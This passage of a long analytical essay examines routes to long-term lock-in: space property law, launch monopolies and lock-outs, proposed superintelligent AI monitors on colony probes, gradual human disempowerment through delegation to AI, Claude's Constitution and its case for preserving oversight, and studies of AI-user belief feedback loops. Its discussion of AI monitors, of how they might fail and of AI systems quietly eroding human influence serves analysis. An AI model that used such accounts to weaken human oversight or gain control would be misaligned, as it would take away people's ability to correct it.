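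Equal shares may not stay equal either. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, and in its epilogue some people buy other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that such sales would make existing fortunes permanent. It compares the plan to the privatisation of Russian industry after the Soviet Union collapsed, when ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them at low prices. In the invented world above, free sales would move the last column towards the middle one. The post suggests making the shares impossible to sell, as with many pension rights, or leaving distant regions to be allocated later. A ban on sales would also block some trades that both sides wanted.

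All of this assumes that others will respect the first claims. *On owning galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to expect today's property rights to survive advanced AI. If those rights don't survive, the outcome will depend on who can take and hold territory, which would make an early lead matter more.

### What the law forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate any part of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. It describes the exploration and use of space as "the province of all mankind". Any member can withdraw with a year's notice.

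The Outer Space Treaty does not specify who owns material that someone has dug up and taken away. On one reading, it is like fish from the high seas, where no country owns the water but a crew owns its catch. On a stricter reading, mining for profit is appropriation by "use", which the treaty forbids.

Several countries have adopted the first reading. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell resources they recover in space, and disclaims US sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, state that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. The Accords also provide for temporary "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others should coordinate with it.

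China and Russia have not signed the Accords and are planning their own lunar base. An opinion piece in The Space Review argues that these rivals would never agree to good formal rules, so the United States should clarify the treaty's principles through its own legislation and the Accords. That approach would leave much of the treaty's interpretation to the countries that arrive first.

The comparison with fishing is reasonable for a few tonnes of lunar ice. But if it applies to any quantity, a company could take Mercury apart to build solar collectors and own every piece without claiming the planet. Other countries could object that the treaty requires "due regard" for their interests, but the treaty sets up no court to decide such disputes.

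### Shutting others out

Legal rights to space are of little use to a country that can't get there. SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, according to a company prospectus quoted in the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026). On 14 November 2026 its Starship rocket reached orbit and its launch tower caught the returning upper stage, a first for a fully reusable upper stage. Forethought's podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why the company could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is in regular use.

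Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, distinguish two ways of using such a lead. In a "soft" lock-out, the leader captures scarce assets that have no good substitute, which makes it more expensive for rivals to enter the space industry. Candidates include the best sites on the Moon and sun-synchronous orbits, from which a satellite passes over each place at the same local time every day. Stone and colleagues think a soft lock-out could help a first mover entrench its lead. A "hard" lock-out would stop rivals from reaching space at all, for instance by destroying their rockets with interceptors during launch.

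A hard lock-out would need a great many interceptors, because satellites in low orbit circle the Earth and most would be out of range of a launch at any moment. Estimates for missile defence give some idea of the number. Scientific American cites an analysis in which stopping one missile takes about 1,900 interceptors, which keeps an average of two within range of every point on Earth. The Congressional Budget Office estimated about 7,800 for a more demanding scenario. A country with nearly all the world's launch capacity might be able to afford this. Its rivals could jam or hack the interceptors, blind them with lasers from the ground, or attack the leader's own launch sites. They might also fear for their nuclear deterrent, since a system that can shoot down rockets may be able to shoot down missiles. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

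The leader could be a company rather than a government. Dreier (2026), in *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure*, describes American agencies and companies as functionally dependent on SpaceX to reach space. SpaceX has reportedly stopped taking new commercial bookings for its older Falcon rockets, and it seems to prefer launching its own data centres to launching its competitors' satellites. It could therefore raise the cost of entry for others without using force.

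### A monitor on every probe

If many groups did settle space, defence-dominance would protect all of them from attack, including the worst. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) lists three dangers. Settlers might waste whole stars in a race to claim more. A rogue colony might create suffering on an astronomical scale. It might also trigger something like vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space that would destroy everything in a bubble growing at the speed of light. Punishment would come far too late, because news of a crime takes millions of years to travel between galaxies.

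The proposed solution is to put a superintelligent AI monitor on every probe. The monitor would remain the strongest power in the colony, inspect large industrial sites and computers, and prevent a short list of prohibited acts. No new probe could leave without a copy of it. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves, and could ask the monitor to enforce contracts with distant partners. Monitors would have to travel with the first probes capable of serious harm, since any sent later might never catch up.

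The monitors would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose there is one for each of the 4.13 billion galaxies in the table above, and each monitor has a one in a billion chance of failing. On average, about four would fail, and if the failures were independent, the chance of having none would be under 2%. Using different designs would guard against a shared fault but make it more likely that at least one monitor was flawed.

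Forethought acknowledges that launching the monitors would itself be a lock-in event. The launch would fix a legal code and the monitors' supremacy, which no colony could vote to end. The code includes respect for property, so the monitors would preserve the first distribution of stars even if defence-dominance turned out to be false. They could accept amendments from a legitimate authority, but somebody would first have to decide who gets a vote. Distant colonies would eventually stop receiving messages and be left with the last version of the code that reached them. Forethought therefore wants people to settle the code only after careful reflection, even if that delays departure. It also suggests that monitors could switch themselves off once galaxies lose contact. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the monitors would enforce only the narrow code.

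### Would trade undo the first distribution?

Goldstein and Salib think the worry about first claims repeats a mistake Marx made. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. They argue that trade moves resources to the people who can make the most of them, regardless of who owned them first. An owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, and a democracy can break up a firm that becomes too powerful. Goldstein and Salib therefore prefer private ownership in medium-sized holdings, even if these are allocated by "seizers keepers". They expect common ownership to weaken the incentive to use resources well, and very small shares to make deals too costly.

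The argument holds for how resources are used, but the first owner still gets paid for them. Suppose someone claims a star system for free and can produce 100 units of value from it, while a buyer could produce 150. At a price of 125, both gain 25 and the system goes to the more productive user. The first owner now has 125 units to spend on other star systems or on political influence, and is richer than if trade had been impossible.

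Carnegie's steel company and Rockefeller's Standard Oil lost control of their markets, but much of the wealth and influence remained with the founders and the institutions they chose. Carnegie sold his company in 1901 and personally received more than $200 million. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, Rockefeller kept shares in the successor companies and became richer as their prices rose. The foundations they set up still give away money more than a century later.

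The forces that wore down such fortunes may be weaker in space. Matter and energy as such have no substitutes, unlike oil, and new inventions will become rare near technological maturity. Owners who do not age need not divide their property among heirs. Trade also gets harder with distance. Forethought imagines a bargain between someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy, in which the person on Earth could keep their side of the bargain for two million years before learning that the other had cheated. People could trade their claims before anyone leaves, but they would then know much less about what the claims are worth.

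Goldstein and Salib accept that an efficient market can leave wealth badly distributed, and they rely on taxes and transfers to correct this. Taxes and transfers work only if the government is stronger than the owners, as the United States was stronger than Standard Oil. A government could tax the owners of space resources while they and their property were still within its reach, but it might have no way to collect from the owners of a well-defended star.

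## Lock-in that nobody decides on

A dictator who wants to rule forever or a company that claims a star is trying to make something last, but values and power could also become fixed as a by-product of millions of decisions by people who didn't intend it. Companies adopt whatever practices keep them in business, ministries give work to AI because it is cheaper, and people ask chatbots for advice. Together, these decisions could settle much of humanity's future before a long reflection began.

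### How farming spread

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the rise of agriculture to show how competition can produce an outcome that nobody chose. Farmers got more food from the same area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Assadi argues that farming wasn't really "the worst mistake in human history", as Jared Diamond called it, because nobody made the decision. A band that foresaw the harm and refused to farm would probably have lost its land.

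Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied doesn't count, and neither does competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections. The definition leaves open whether the result is good or bad.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of reduced uncertainty about the future, and the victory of farming fits that definition awkwardly. Farming might have won in almost any version of history. If an observer who had watched millions of civilisations would have expected it to win, its victory removed little uncertainty. We do not yet know whether competition or deliberate choice will decide such questions in future. On their definition, lock-in could therefore happen when people lose their last good chance to restrain competition, perhaps long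 before anyone sees the result.

If technology eventually stops advancing, whichever practices are most competitive at that point could remain dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what decision-makers want. Assadi imagines digital minds that can easily copy and modify themselves, and that gradually become more committed to their work or more afraid of doing it badly. In an extreme case that Bostrom suggests, they might lose consciousness because it did not help them compete. If these minds later gained the power to choose their future, they would choose it using values they had already acquired through competition.

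Today many countries can keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. This freedom may not last. It depends partly on people living far above subsistence, which population growth could eventually end. It also depends on rapid technological change, which keeps shifting the advantage to different practices before any one of them can take over.

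To see why the speed of change matters, suppose that 1% of communities adopt a practice that makes them grow 1% a year faster than the rest. After 50 years they still make up only 1.6% of the total, so if a new technology then removes their advantage, they will have gained little. If the advantage lasts, their share reaches 99% after about 920 years. AI systems could multiply much faster than human communities. With an advantage of 1% a day, the same rise would take about two and a half years.

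### What could restrain competition

Assadi finds it difficult to see how people could prevent an evolutionary future without at least one of three conditions:

- a world government that bans advantageous but unwanted practices;
- strong coordination, in which separate powers agree to avoid such practices and keep to the agreement; or
- defence-dominance, which lets a community ignore its competitors because they can't conquer it.

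Anyone who is confident that humanity will choose its future therefore has to be confident that at least one of these will arise. For example, someone might give world government a 50% chance, coordination a 50% chance if there is no world government, and defence-dominance a 50% chance if there is neither. The chance of having none of them is then 0.5³, or 12.5%. If competition always wins in their absence, an evolutionary future is at least that likely, and it could be more likely because a world government might fail to restrain competition. Bringing the minimum below 1% would require raising each estimate to about 79%.

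Any of the three conditions could also cause a different kind of lock-in. A world government or a pact between great powers might become entrenched, and defence-dominance would protect whoever claimed resources first.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested separating deliberation from competition. At present, people who stop to think about what they want may lose ground to rivals who don't. AI systems could instead compete on people's behalf by earning money, managing investments and defending their owners, who would take as long as they liked to decide what to do with the proceeds. Someone who deliberated for fifty years would then have as much influence at the end as someone who had decided at once.

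For this to work, careful owners' AI systems would have to compete as well as reckless owners' systems. That may be difficult, because an owner who forbids deception or pollution gives up some profit. If these restrictions reduce growth by only 0.1% a year, an owner who started level with a rival will have about 37% of the rival's wealth after 1,000 years. The deliberation would also need protection, because rivals who could not take someone's property might try to change that person's mind instead, and persuasive AI could make that easy.

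### Giving away control one task at a time

Christiano's proposal relies on people getting back the power they have delegated. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary delegation could make this impossible, even without a coup or a sudden takeover by AI. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
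2. People influence them through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one system causes losses in others, because wealth can buy political power and political power can create wealth.
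6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable even to secure what they need to live.

People have influence partly because their labour is needed, which is easy to overlook because that need has never gone away. Even a selfish ruler has some reason to keep workers healthy and educated, because their work pays for the state. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to represent its citizens. Markets might also cater less to people as AI systems control more resources and make more economic decisions. AI-generated material could crowd out the culture that people make for one another.

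People could take each of these steps for good reasons. A firm that kept its human managers after AI had become better and cheaper would lose customers. A minister who refused AI advice might make worse decisions than one who accepted it. Going back would become harder over time, since the skills needed to run things without AI would disappear from disuse. Eventually a government that wanted to reverse course might have to give up most of the country's output.

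### Whether voters could keep control

Goldstein and Salib reply that if AI replaced most workers, a large majority of voters would want the government to tax AI and share the money, because they would not want to starve. People who received a large share of that money would remain the economy's main customers, so firms would still have to make what those people wanted.

In a simple example, an economy produces 100 units of income. The 1% of people who own AI systems receive 90 units, and everyone else earns 10 in wages. If the government takes half of the AI income and divides it equally among the whole population, the other 99% together have about 55 units, which is more than the owners have to spend, although AI did most of the work. The 99% would have much less influence over the economy if AI systems themselves owned most of the wealth and voters could not tax it.

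The worry about states that live off AI taxes comes from research on "rentier states", such as the Gulf oil states, which depend on income from a resource and need little from their citizens. Goldstein and Salib argue that the comparison is wrong. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose analysis they examine, used the term for states that live mainly on rents from abroad and need only a few people to collect them. Taxes on AI owned by a country's own citizens would not fit that description. They also point to Norway, which has a lot of oil but remains responsive to its citizens because the government needs voters' consent and private firms' help to extract it.

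Norway is good evidence that an established democracy can survive a resource boom, since it was a democracy long before it found oil. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people's labour. Ownership would matter too, and Goldstein and Salib reasonably criticize Kulveit and colleagues for saying little about it. A country whose government owned a single dominant AGI would resemble a Gulf state much more closely than one where millions of citizens owned competing systems.

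Goldstein and Salib also doubt that human labour would necessarily lose its value. Suppose an AI system earns $500 an hour doing research and could do in one hour what a human nurse does in five. It would be worth paying nurses up to $100 an hour to keep the AI on research. In this example, making the AI more valuable as a researcher raises the nurses' wages. The effect reverses if AI needs the same scarce land or energy as people, because its owners could then outbid people for what they need to live.

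The reply is weakest where it assumes that votes will remain effective. Elsewhere in the same paper, Goldstein and Salib use a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the rich extend the vote because the poor might otherwise revolt. A promise to share wealth would not be enough, because the rich could break it once the danger had passed. The right to vote is harder to take back. If AI removed the threat of revolt, elites in this model would have no reason to give anyone new the vote. Existing voters would keep theirs but lose one means of defending it. Redistribution therefore offers more protection to people who already live in democracies than to those who do not, especially if voters establish it while the state still needs their work.

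Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual disempowerment on different grounds. It points out that the feedback in such scenarios only makes matters worse, whereas people in real societies resist by organising, protesting and changing the law. People also act on what they expect to happen, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of AI might therefore cause upheaval well before AI could do most jobs.

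This makes an unopposed decline unlikely, but the opposition might still fail. Strikes would lose much of their force once AI could do the strikers' work. A country that restricted AI might also fall behind those that didn't, so competition could undo what the protesters had achieved unless countries coordinated.

### Documents that set an AI's values

People who delegate work to AI also rely on the values its developer gave it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to have. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude.

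Such a document could influence later models in several ways. Claude uses the constitution to write some kinds of training data, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses the constitution to rank responses. The document credits several Claude models among its authors and commits Anthropic to working with Claude to find reasons to update the norms Claude is trained on. Other developers can also copy the text, because Anthropic has put it in the public domain.

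Askell and colleagues call the text a "perpetual work in progress". They expect parts of it to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect", and they intend to revise it as they learn more.

Askell and colleagues write that humanity need not get everything about the arrival of powerful AI right, but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". This is much of their reason for asking Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when it is confident that its reasoning is correct. Training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values without knowing it, and people need to be able to correct those values before they spread. They don't want complete obedience either, because everything would then depend on the good intentions of whoever was in charge. For now they want Claude to accept more correction than would ultimately be ideal, and plan to give it more autonomy as trust grows.

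A promise to revise a document is useful only if the revisers can recognise its mistakes. Suppose each new model takes 80% of its values from data written by the previous model and 20% from a newly revised document, and the first model has a flaw. If the revisers always keep the flaw out of the document, about 11% of the flaw (0.8¹⁰) remains after ten more models. But the revisers may rely on the current model's advice. If half of that model's flaw gets into each new revision, every model inherits 90% of the previous model's flaw, and about 35% of the original flaw remains after ten. If all of it gets in, the flaw never shrinks, however often they revise the document.

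At present, the constitution looks more like a source of path dependence than of lock-in, because Anthropic can still retrain its models and competitors write their own documents. That could change if nearly all developers came to use the same text, or if the people who revise it learned most of what they knew from models trained on it.

### Echoes between AI and its users

Ordinary users may help create a similar loop. AI companies train models on what people write and prefer, and those models then influence both. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this feedback could eventually lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs.

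Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. The people keep taking measurements, each with some random error. At every step, each person combines their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI combines the estimates of all the people. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Nobody realises that the AI's estimate already includes their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

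Each time an opinion passes from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is below 1, the weight shrinks with each round trip, and everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is above 1, the weight grows exponentially. New measurements then arrive too slowly to outweigh old opinions, so errors in the earliest measurements decide the result, and the probability of ever reaching the truth is zero. When Qiu and colleagues set the number at 0.9, their simulations converged on the truth. At 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false value.

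With 100 people, raising both weights from 0.09 to 0.11 makes a great difference. At 0.09, each round trip multiplies an opinion's weight by 0.81, so all its echoes together add up to about four times the original. At 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21, and after 50 round trips the opinion has almost 14,000 times its original weight.

Whether an AI with 100 million users would cause lock-in depends on how it combines their opinions. The total weight it gives to all its users is (*N* − 1)λ₁. If it averages their opinions rather than adding up their confidence, this total is 1, and lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. They also note that fact-checking, and abilities that AI acquires independently of people, could work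 against lock-in.

They then simulated the process in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played both an authority and the 100 people who consulted it, whose initial opinions came from an online debating forum. The authority summarised everyone's opinions, and the people revised their own according to how much they had been told to trust it. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court, opinions began in two camps, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, they had gathered around 0.9. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

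The simulation shows that such a loop can reduce disagreement between copies of a language model. It is much weaker evidence about people, who differ more from one another and have other sources of information. Since the same model played everyone, its leanings may also have influenced the final opinions. The simulated people received no new evidence about the topics. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include some, because beliefs are only locked in if evidence fails to change them.

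### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted more than five million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity is high when two concepts chosen at random from users' messages tend to be far apart in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

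Over the whole year, this diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The main evidence for a loop is how the trend in diversity changed on the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Gradual changes, such as users becoming more experienced, are unlikely to explain a sudden downward bend on one of those dates. The main measure showed a statistically significant downward bend at all three switches with enough data, although some of the other measures gave a different result for one of them.

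Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for differences in language, time and length of conversation. The table shows, on six measures, how each user's diversity changed with each model update. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation that the statistical model leaves unexplained makes the effects comparable. The *p*-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if updates made no difference.

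| Measure of diversity | Change per update (standard deviations) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the tree, all concepts | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Distance in the tree, without repeated templates | −0.04 | 0.35 |
| Distance in the tree, moral, political and religious concepts (main measure) | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Depth in the tree, same concepts | −0.001 | 0.98 |
| Variety of topics, same concepts | −0.11 | 0.04 |
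| Difference between conversations, same concepts | −0.11 | 0.03 |

All six effects are negative, but only two are statistically significant, and even the largest are small. The results are also not independent, because they come from overlapping sets of conversations.

The cause of the changes is also uncertain. A new version may be better at some tasks, so people may start using it for different things without changing their beliefs. Another event around the same dates may also have contributed, and the GPT-4 data have a four-month gap. Qiu and colleagues do not know whether OpenAI trained on these conversations, and they assume that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general. They describe their evidence as preliminary and call for randomised experiments, which could, for example, alter a chatbot's answers for some people but not others.

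The diversity of concepts can also fall without people agreeing more. If everyone began asking about abortion, this measure would fall even if their opinions about it had moved further apart. The data are therefore consistent with a feedback loop, but they do not show that anyone's values have become harder to change.

### When values trail behind the world

Personal assistants could slow changes in values even if they never misled anyone. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind model an assistant that learns what its user values and then reinforces it. *V* stands for the user's values, *M* for the assistant's model of them, and *E* for the values that would best suit current conditions. Without social influence, they change as follows:

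d*V*/d*t* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

d*M*/d*t* = λ(*V* − *M*)

Here *w* is the rate at which the user learns from the world, α is the strength of the assistant's pull towards its picture of the user, and λ is the rate at which it updates that picture. If conditions change at a constant speed *v*, the user and the assistant eventually change at the same speed but stay behind. The assistant's model must then trail the user by *v*/λ, because only a gap of that size makes it move at speed *v*. It therefore pulls the user backwards with a strength of α*v*/λ. To keep moving at speed *v* despite this pull, the user must trail conditions by

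*E* − *V* = (*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

This agrees with Tomašev and colleagues' result, *v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*). With *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1, the values of a user without an assistant trail conditions by 0.1. An assistant with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.05 widens the gap elevenfold, to 1.1. The user's values then suit the conditions of 110 time steps ago instead of 10. The last column of the table shows how long the user takes to close half the gap after a single sudden change in conditions.

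| Assistant | α | λ | Gap | Steps to recover halfway from a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.1 | 7 |
| Weak pull, moderate updating | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11 |
| Strong pull, fast updating | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Strong pull, slow updating | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 69 |

An assistant that updates quickly therefore does little harm in this model, even if it influences its users strongly. One that updates slowly keeps drawing them back toward the values they used to hold. They may not notice, because the model assumes that people use an assistant for as long as it agrees with them, and an assistant and user who become outdated together continue to agree. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

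The paper calls the result value lock-in, but in its basic model the result is only a delay. The paper proves that the effects of any sudden change fade as long as the user keeps learning from the world. In one simulation, a population with strong assistants seemed stuck after a large change, but the run ended 120 steps later, and by the paper's proof the population would have recovered eventually. A delay could still matter a great deal in an acute period. If people had to make an irreversible choice during the delay, they would make it with outdated values.

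Two extensions of the model can keep people behind permanently. In one, users learn about the world through the assistant, and what it tells them partly reflects its outdated picture of them. If this picture makes up 90% of what users learn from, the gap in the last row of the table grows from 1.1 to 12.8. At 100%, users have no direct contact with the world and never catch up.

The other extension adds a fixed set of values chosen by the developer, like a constitution that nobody revises. The assistant is drawn towards both the user's values and the developer's. If the two pulls are equally strong and the other numbers stay as in the last row, the user's values settle 71% of the way from those that suit current conditions to the developer's. When conditions keep changing, the user's values move at only 29% of the speed of that change, so the gap between them and the values that suit current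 conditions grows without limit. A developer could prevent this by revising its constitution, so Askell and colleagues' commitment to revise theirs is important.

Institutions could slow down as well. Tomašev and colleagues consider a society whose conditions partly follow what its people already value, as laws do in a democracy. If institutions adapt to people as fast as people learn from the world, a society without assistants changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. With the strong, slowly updating assistants, it changes at one twelfth of that speed. Values and laws would appear to suit each other fairly well, so people might not notice that both had almost stopped changing.

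The models from Qiu and colleagues and from Tomašev and colleagues have different implications for how closely an AI should follow its users. In Qiu and colleagues' Bayesian model, an AI that gives more weight to users' beliefs makes permanent error more likely, because one AI repeats everybody's opinions to everybody else as if they were new evidence. In Tomašev and colleagues' model of personal assistants, an AI that learns faster from its user does less harm, because each assistant serves one person and the harm comes from outdated information. A real chatbot may have both problems, so developers who updated it more often might keep its information more current but also make it repeat users' opinions to one another more strongly.

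All the numbers in the assistant model come from equations and simulations, and nobody has measured α or λ in real people. The model also treats values as points in space and assumes that the assistant always pulls its user towards the past. Its measure of success assumes that people ought to adapt to new conditions. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this assumption would be wrong if society were moving towards, say, weaker human rights, because the delay would then protect people. The model leaves out births and deaths, so it cannot show what happens over many generations.

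Experiments they cite do show that AI can influence opinions. People who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy, and short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. These results support the assumption that AI can have a lasting influence, but not the model's assumption that it pulls people back towards their old values, because in the conspiracy experiment AI moved people away from beliefs they already held.

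## Whether a stable interval can come before lock-in

A long reflection would have to start before any route to lock-in was complete, and it would have to block every route for as long as it lasted. Critics doubt that this is possible. They argue that making the world safe would already settle too many questions, that someone would refuse to cooperate, that stopping them would take a government nobody could later remove, and that events will move too fast.

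### Irreversible steps towards safety

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker tests the plan on nuclear war, the best understood of the large risks. The danger comes more from politics than from the weapons, so removing it might take a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear arms. But how to govern the world is one of the questions people would want to answer during the long reflection. Stocker thinks pandemics and misaligned AI might require similar political changes.

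The same problem arises with changes to human beings. MacAskill has suggested that people might enhance their own intelligence before they reflect, but whether to do so is itself a question for the reflection. A debate of 10,000 years spans about 500 generations, and Stocker doubts that they would all make sacrifices for people so remote from them. People who expected to live until the debate ended would have a stake in the result, but somebody would have to extend human life before the debate about whether to do so had finished.

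Ord partly answers this objection by defining existential security as a risk that is low and stays low, which need not mean zero. In a passage of *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes, Ord guesses that the best way to reach it is with the "bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He is wary of a world government with a single point of control, because it could become totalitarian or lock in bad values. Stocker's objection therefore applies more strongly to MacAskill's early version, in which humanity cuts the risk to basically zero before it reflects. The last part of a risk is usually the hardest to remove, and a government that promised to remove it might have to monitor every laboratory in the world.

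Much then depends on which steps people could later reverse.

| Step towards safety | Could people reverse it? | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on a type of weapon, with inspections | Yes, because the knowledge survives | Very little |
| Cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere | Yes, because the particles fall out within a few years | Temperatures would rise again quickly |
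| A world government with the only army | Only if the government agrees | Nobody outside it could force the issue |
| Drugs that improve thinking | Yes, by no longer taking them | Users may not want to go back |
| Inherited genetic changes | Partly, in later generations | The changed people would be the ones deciding |
| Much longer lives | In principle | Those who benefit would have to accept an earlier death |

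An expiry date can help with some of these. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways of keeping humanity's options open. But the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet its powers for only four years, and the time limit made no difference. An expiry date works only if those who hold the power can't extend it by themselves. Each country in a temporary agreement would therefore need enough independent strength to leave when the agreement ended, and that strength would also let it leave early.

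### The reward for moving first

The first group to settle the galaxy might gain so much that breaking the interval would be in its selfish interest. Stocker compares this with the Allies' decision to build the atomic bomb, which put humanity at risk but may have been a rational way to deny the weapon to the Axis powers. He adds that if people expect somebody to move early, waiting is worth less to them, which gives them more reason to move early too. He concludes that the interval has no chance of lasting to the end once everyone knows that breaking it is selfishly rational.

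Whether the interval would collapse depends on what the groups want. Suppose a group values a completed reflection at 100, making an early grab at 60, and losing out to another group's grab at 10. If *q* is the chance that nobody else moves early, waiting is worth 100*q* + 10(1 − *q*), which exceeds 60 when *q* is above 56%. With ten rivals acting independently, the group would have to think each one at least 94% likely to wait. With 100 rivals, the figure is 99.4%. The interval would collapse if trust fell below these levels, or if any group valued a grab at more than 100, since that group would move even if it expected everyone else to wait.

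Policing lowers the expected value of a grab. If the others had an even chance of stopping it and leaving the culprit with nothing, the grab would be worth only 30, and waiting would be better whenever *q* was above 22%.

Some danger would remain every year, because governments change and leaders make mistakes. The table shows how likely an interval is to last if that danger stays constant.

| Yearly chance of a break | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
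|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.0043% | practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If the risk of breakdown is 0.1% a year, MacAskill's 10,000-year debate has about one chance in 22,000 of reaching its end. Even keeping the risk that low would be hard. If 200 countries could each break the interval independently, each country's yearly chance of doing so would have to be at most one in 200,000.

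One reply is to make moving first less attractive. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree, before either knows which will build superintelligence first, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of all resources to a 20% chance of having everything. If satisfaction rises with the square root of resources, for example, the guaranteed share gives 45% of the satisfaction of owning everything, while the gamble gives 20% on average. Someone who values every extra galaxy as much as the first would gain nothing from the bargain. The two countries also have to agree early, because a country that has won has no reason to sign. The loser then needs a way to hold the winner to its promise.

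The other reply is that the risk need not stay constant. The interval could last indefinitely if the yearly risk kept falling fast enough, as with Ord's existential security. But a regime that keeps getting better at preventing defection looks a lot like one that has reached lock-in escape velocity.

### What enforcement would take

Stocker thinks that only authoritarian institutions could prevent people from acting on these incentives. Hanson believes that an interval would require suppressing far more than a few ambitious groups. Many small choices move in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Nobody voted on whether to build most suburbs around the car, for example, and rebuilding them now would be ruinously expensive. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than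 preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks it could fairly be called "world government".

He also expects such a regime to change the people living under it. They would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal, and the regime might last forever.

If 50 blocs must all agree to end the interval, and each is 95% likely to do so independently of the others, the chance that they all agree is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The founders could instead have the interval end unless all 50 vote to extend it, but then the chance of an extension at the first vote would be only about 8%, even if each bloc were 95% likely to favour one. Requiring a two-thirds majority would avoid both problems, but it would let that majority take an irreversible step despite everyone else's objections.

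Goldstein and Salib make a related argument about economic growth. Growth of 3% a year, modest by recent standards, multiplies output about 370 times in 200 years. A society that wanted to spend 200 years preparing for a change that large would first have to block the growth. Goldstein and Salib wonder whether this would mean banning space settlement and AI development, and they suspect that a plan that sounds liberal in the abstract would become illiberal in practice.

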